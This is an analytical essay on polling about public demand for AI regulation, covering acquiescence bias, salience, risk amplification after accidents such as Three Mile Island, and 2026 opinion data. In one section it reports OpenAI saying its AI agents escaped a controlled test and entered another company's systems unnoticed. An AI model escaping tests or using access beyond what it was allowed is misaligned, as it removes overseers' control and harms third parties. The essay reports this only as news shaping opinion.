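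The researchers asked people three factual questions, on face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right were more likely to say that AI requires regulation, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument. Knowing about AI is only one form of familiarity, but it doesn't make people think that rules are unnecessary.

Unlike Bullock's team, they found that trust in government and in technology firms made no difference. This may be because the two studies measured different outcomes. People who trust technology companies can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", since that could mean very light rules, but they are less likely to want to slow the companies down.

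### Would people agree to any rule?

Some evidence supports the sceptic's objection that these polls show very little, because people tend to agree with whatever sounds responsible. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked them to rate each from 1 to 7. Proposals that promised to promote innovation, or that left the rules to technology firms, got lower ratings than the alternatives but still averaged above the neutral point. People seem to like the idea of regulating AI almost regardless of what the regulation is for.

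People also find specific questions harder to answer. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were unsure.

However, people's tendency to agree with any statement seems to have only a small effect on these results. Bullock's team asked people how much they supported government regulation that slows AI down, and how much they opposed it. Someone who consistently rates their support at 5 out of 7 should rate their opposition at 3, so the two answers should add up to 8. If the tendency to agree raises each answer by *a* points, they will add up to 8 + 2*a*. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, which add up to 8.30, so *a* is 0.15. Removing it lowers average support from 4.90 to 4.75, so most of the lean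 towards regulation remains.

Making people choose between two proposals avoids the problem, because they can't agree with both. The seven-country survey also did this, and a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. That gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Allowing for this, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the two aims differed. The proposal shown first won 56% of the time, whatever its content. The preference for safety is therefore real, but only about twice as strong as the effect of being shown first.

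Careless answers don't explain the preference. About 39% of the sample failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". When the researchers left these people out, the preferences became slightly stronger.

### Would people accept a cost?

A large majority of Americans still support AI rules when a poll question mentions a drawback, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, summarised a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When the question added that the government should keep such rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", 80% still agreed, including 79% of Republicans.

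But around two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and for them slower development is a second benefit of oversight. The more informative group is people who are content with the pace or want it to be faster. We would need the individual answers to see how many of them also accepted slower development.

People might respond differently if the trade-off affected them personally. Researchers could ask whether they would still want safety testing if it made the chatbot they use at work twice as expensive, or made it arrive a year later than a foreign rival. That would be closer to the situation of a Fairbanks household facing a ban on burning wood. Comfort should also matter most in this situation, since people who depend on a product have more to lose from restricting it.

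Ratings of importance have a similar weakness, because people can call every goal important. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This suggests that people would choose human control if they had to pick one goal, but they rated each goal separately.

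### How much people care

The argument that public demand for oversight is weak could most easily be right about salience, but salience is also the measure with the least evidence. To measure it, pollsters have to ask about AI alongside the cost of living, health care, immigration and the other issues that compete for voters' attention. None of the polls above does that. Even the Fox News poll headlined with voters' view that AI regulation is urgent shows only how people see the issue when a pollster raises it.

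Indirect evidence on whether AI will influence elections is mixed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of Americans had heard a moderate amount or more about AI. But an issue influences elections mainly when voters think one party would handle it better. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Even people who care a great deal about AI have no obvious way to vote on it if they trust neither party.

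Public demand has been liveliest over data centres. Opposition to new ones in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, and 44% of respondents were strongly opposed in the second. Over the same period, the share who wanted more regulation of AI barely changed. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres have taken a prominent role in major political races. Heavy users of AI were nearly as opposed to the data centres as people who never use AI.

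People may object to a data centre because of noise, electricity bills or the environment, and 48% expect AI to be bad for environmental protection. A company could meet those objections by building somewhere else, without making its models any safer, so it would be a mistake to count opposition to data centres as demand for oversight of powerful AI.

### Which AI the polls are about

Nearly all these questions are about AI in general. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the US, Annenberg about regulating AI and Pew about the use of AI in daily life. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Gallup asked about the most relevant specific rule, and 72% said that independent experts should test and evaluate AI products and services. Such a rule could cover the most capable models, but equally a photo editor or a hiring tool.

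Bullock's questions about bans are the main exception, since they concern systems smarter than humans. They also partly test whether dread drives demand for oversight. If it does, using AI shouldn't affect support for controlling the most advanced systems. With only demographic traits held fixed, people with more exposure to AI gave less support to slowing AI development generally (a coefficient of −0.16), but their support for the bans was not significantly lower (−0.06). The difference is probably too large to be chance. Familiarity seems to reduce support for slowing AI in general more than it reduces support for banning AI smarter than humans.

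This fits the dread account, though the researchers didn't measure dread. Average support for the three bans ranged from 4.64 to 4.82, slightly below support for regulation that slows AI down, and opinions varied widely, so the finding doesn't mean that the public demands especially strict control of frontier systems. But a ban is a much stronger measure than a slowdown, so similar scores might reflect greater concern about the advanced systems.

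A survey question about frontier developers would have to name them and describe the regulator's power. For example, it might ask whether the government should be able to stop a company releasing its most capable model until independent experts have tested it, even if this delayed a product that the respondent uses. Asking both users and non-users would test the comfort and dread predictions together, and mentioning the delay would give users something to lose.

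## How accidents and warnings change perceived risk

Someone who has used a chatbot a thousand times without harm has some reason to feel at ease with it, but an accident may change that. Research on older technologies suggests that a small accident can alarm a whole country while one with many victims goes almost unnoticed, depending largely on what people think the accident means.

### Signal value

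The *signal value* of an accident is how far people take it as a warning of worse to come. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, contrast a train wreck with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic-engineering laboratory. The wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar and people think they understand how trains fail. The small accident may cause great concern if people conclude that nobody properly understands or controls the technology.

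Laplace's rule of succession, extended to cover accidents, explains part of this. After k accidents in N uses, the estimated chance of harm at the next use is

(k + 1) / (N + 2)

When N is large, one more accident multiplies this estimate by about (k + 2) / (k + 1). So the first accident about doubles it, however long the clean record, while the 101st raises it by only about 1%. But for someone with 998 harmless uses, doubling means going from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is little reason for alarm. People become alarmed when an accident makes them think they misunderstood the technology.

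Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, describes that change of mind better. Suppose Maria sees a 10% chance that AI developers can't control their systems. If they can't, she expects an AI system to escape from a test in a given year with a probability of 50%. If they can, she puts it at 1%. When she hears of an escape, her estimate that developers lack control becomes

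(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

When a chatbot gives her a wrong date, her estimate stays at 10%, because chatbots make such mistakes whether or not their developers are in control. If a company persuades her that even careful developers have a 20% chance of an escape, news of one raises her estimate only to 22%. Much of the argument after an accident is about how likely it would have been if the developers had been careful.

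Nobody carries such exact numbers around. The calculation does show that a strong reaction to an accident that hurt nobody can be perfectly reasonable.

### Three Mile Island

In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released some radioactivity. Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the release, but they count the accident among the most damaging to society in American history. It ruined the plant owner's finances and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power. They suggest that it may also have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

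News coverage added to the fear. During the accident, journalists reported that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow the top off and release radioactive material. The explosion never happened, but people can easily picture and remember a possible disaster with a deadline.

Some of the response may have increased the danger. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, but shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor, as take-off and landing are for aircraft.

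People already dreaded nuclear power before the accident. A year earlier, the 1978 study had put it at the extreme of both the dread and the unknown factors, so the accident confirmed what many people already suspected. A calmer public might have taken the same event as proof that the safety systems worked.

Three Mile Island illustrates signal value well but doesn't test it. Kasperson and colleagues give no poll figures from before and after the accident. Anyone can also easily say that an accident had high signal value after seeing the reaction. In a proper test, people would rate how ominous different accidents are, and researchers would then check whether those ratings predict what happens after real ones.

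### How a danger grows or shrinks on its way to the public

Most people learn about accidents in reactors or AI laboratories secondhand. Kasperson and colleagues call the way such news is passed on the *social amplification of risk*, by analogy with a stereo receiver that can turn a signal up or down. The "stations" that do this include scientists, regulators, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each one selects part of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a new version.

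Scientists can be the first to select which risks the public hears about. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The public was worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency focused on food and groundwater, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

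Kasperson's team name four features of information that can make a danger seem larger, whether or not the information is accurate: its volume, disputes among experts, drama, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. They also quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, which fits the results of the replication by Efendić's team.

Perceived risk can also shrink. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of risks that attract relatively little public interest, though all three kill people. Experience can lower perceived risk, as years of driving do, or raise it, as living through a flood does.

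The effects of an accident can spread well beyond the people involved. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. AI companies could face the same problem, because people who hear that one company's system has escaped may not distinguish between developers.

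This framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It can attribute panic to stations amplifying the risk and indifference to stations attenuating it. The 1988 paper presented the framework as a starting point for a theory and left open whether such a theory would ever predict particular public reactions.

### What the framework implies for AI

A fault in a familiar product, such as a chatbot inventing a quotation, should have low signal value because people have seen such faults before and think they know the consequences. An event that makes developers seem unable to control their systems should have high signal value, even if it does little damage.

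Kasperson and colleagues listed events that are likely to alarm people, with the conclusion that people may draw from each. Several have close counterparts in the AI news of 2026, as told in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026):

| Event on the 1988 list | What people may conclude | Counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | AI agents left a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems |
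| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | A researcher left Anthropic, fearing that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence |
| Scientists dispute a health study | Experts don't understand the hazard | Specialists disagree about the odds that AI will destroy humanity |

Nothing on the list corresponds to the calls for a slowdown that leaders of AI companies made in 2026. In 1988 the typical company reassured the public, and people discounted the reassurance because the company had an interest in giving it. A warning against the speaker's own interest ought to be more credible, but Quinnipiac University found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders.

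### Polls around the incidents of 2026

OpenAI has said that over the summer its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled test and entered another company's systems. It also said that neither company knew at first. By the start of September, such incidents were prominent enough that PBS News explained them to a general audience in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026).

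This was about as clear a case of a high-signal event as one could ask for. Unfortunately, no pollster seems to have asked the same question about developers' control of their systems shortly before and shortly after the reports. The nearest substitutes are questions that happen to have an earlier reading:

| Question | Earlier reading | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on society is negative (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
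| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the question began in March, but the rise is small enough to be chance. With a margin of error of 3 points on each poll, the margin on the difference between two is about 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. To have an 80% probability of detecting a real rise from 36% to 39%, the pollsters would need

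2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.375 × 0.625 / 0.03² ≈ 4,100

people in each poll, and the September one had 1,277. The August poll may also have come after the first reports, in which case it isn't a "before" reading at all.

Answers to Quinnipiac's question about AI and day-to-day life barely changed over the whole summer. That would count against the idea of signal value if the question had been about developers' control of AI, but a person can be horrified by the escape of an AI agent and still expect the same things as before from the assistant on their phone. The framework predicts changes in beliefs about the most capable systems, and Quinnipiac published no earlier result for its question about human survival, so that question can't show whether those beliefs changed.

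The share of people who said "too fast" hardly changed either, and that question does concern AI development in general. If the incidents had transformed opinion of AI as a whole, this share would probably have changed more.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose by 19 points among liberals in three years but didn't rise among conservatives. Both groups had access to the same news, so an event alone can't account for the difference. This fits the claim by Kasperson and colleagues that political and social groups interpret a danger for their members, and that a risk in a political conflict soon becomes tied to an ideology. President Trump's resistance to slowing AI down may have affected conservatives' and liberals' views differently. But ChatGPT, layoffs and two presidents also fall within those three years and may have influenced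 opinion too.

Other polls from that September each give only one reading. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings.

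Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because the reports about agents, the resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown all came within a few weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of those calls. These polls can't show whether people reacted to the escape or to powerful people being frightened by it.

Demand for oversight was high both before and after the incidents. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Gallup's figure for a similar question a year earlier was 80%. The two questions were worded differently, so the six-point difference is weak evidence that demand rose.

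### Waymo's freeway pause

Self-driving cars, which the public can see on the street, are a second case from the same year. In November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

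Waymo said that nobody was hurt. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company also had an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The state still called the cars an "imminent hazard".

If one human driver ignores a road closure, we learn almost nothing about other drivers. But Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake by one suggests that the others would make it too. A single incident is therefore better evidence about a fleet than about a population of drivers, and the same is true of millions of copies of one AI model.

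There appears to be no poll that shows whether the pause changed opinion. The available readings were published before it or at about the same time, and they are mixed:

- Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported in October that Americans seemed to be warming to the cars.
- YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 people's impression of Waymo had worsened while more of them would consider using it.
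- YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.
- Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, described a poll in which people accepted tests only with a human driver behind the wheel.

In the Waymo tracking data, willingness to ride and a good impression of the company diverged. If comfort came from liking a product, the two should have risen together.

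### Do extinction warnings drown out other worries?

Researchers can randomly assign people to see warnings about AI, but not to experience accidents. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used random assignment to test the common complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity takes attention away from the harm it already does. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

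The catastrophe headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Participants in general remained much more worried about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

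This large randomized experiment is good evidence against the complaint as far as people's opinions go. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it in support of its title, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that one worry doesn't push out another. The positive correlations between all 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study are better evidence that worries about AI go together.

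The experiment also can't show what happens to attention, which is more limited than concern. People can be very worried about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited days. Kasperson and colleagues expected repeated stories about one risk to draw attention away from others, and their expectation and the experiment's result could both be right.

### Which warnings move people to act?

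The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, looked for the messages most likely to make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

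Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw a given message about three times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came next and varied least from one message to another. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. The researchers say this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with risks that touch their own lives, but they did not test these explanations.

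The method only ranks messages against each other. Some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would persuade people, so the result doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could matter a lot. One about an AI therapist made the whole mental health theme do worse, and a better-written warning of extinction might have made the extinction theme do better.

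As a campaign, Seismic has every reason to want to know which messages work, but it also uses the ranking to support the strategy its paper recommends. A repeat by researchers with no campaign to run would be valuable. The ranking is at least plausible, since superintelligence also came near the bottom in the Clearer Thinking study that month. Seismic ran its test before the events of 2026, after which far more people may find loss of control easy to imagine.

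In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So even a message that people choose as compelling may not lead them to demand oversight.

The paper also has some evidence of real behaviour from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the best-known public warnings, including the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the news reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. This doesn't fit well with the simple prediction about signal value, because a chatbot is a familiar product. A child's death may well have shown people a danger they hadn't known the product had, but if so, familiarity limits concern only about the kinds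 of fault people already expect.

### From minutes to months

Message tests probably measure close to the largest effect that one message will have on a person. Participants answer within minutes of reading, and Seismic collected all its answers in two days. Participants also read messages that they might have scrolled past at home, and nobody is there to contradict what they read.

A small model shows why this can mislead in both directions. Say that a message raises worry by e points and that a share r of the effect survives each day. After d days, e × rᵈ is left. If the same message arrives every day, the effects pile up towards

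e / (1 − r)

If 90% of the added worry carries over from each day to the next (r = 0.9, an invented figure), a warning that raises worry by 4 points on the day still adds 1.9 points after a week and 0.2 after a month. A one-off test on the day of the warning therefore exaggerates what a single warning achieves. But a daily news item that adds only 1 point each time eventually raises worry by 10 points, and a one-off test would miss that buildup.

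The same sum applies to reassurance. If each day's harmless use of a chatbot lowers worry by 0.2 points, the total reduction settles at 2 points. The 4-point warning outweighs this for only about six days. On these numbers, people would get over most accidents fairly quickly unless something kept them in the news.

After Three Mile Island, regulators wrote stricter rules and public opposition grew. Kasperson and colleagues call such responses *secondary impacts*, and they can last after people have forgotten the headlines. So the lasting effect of the 2026 incidents may depend less on how frightened people were in September than on whether investigations, court cases or new laws followed. To measure that effect, pollsters would have to ask the same people the September questions again several months later.
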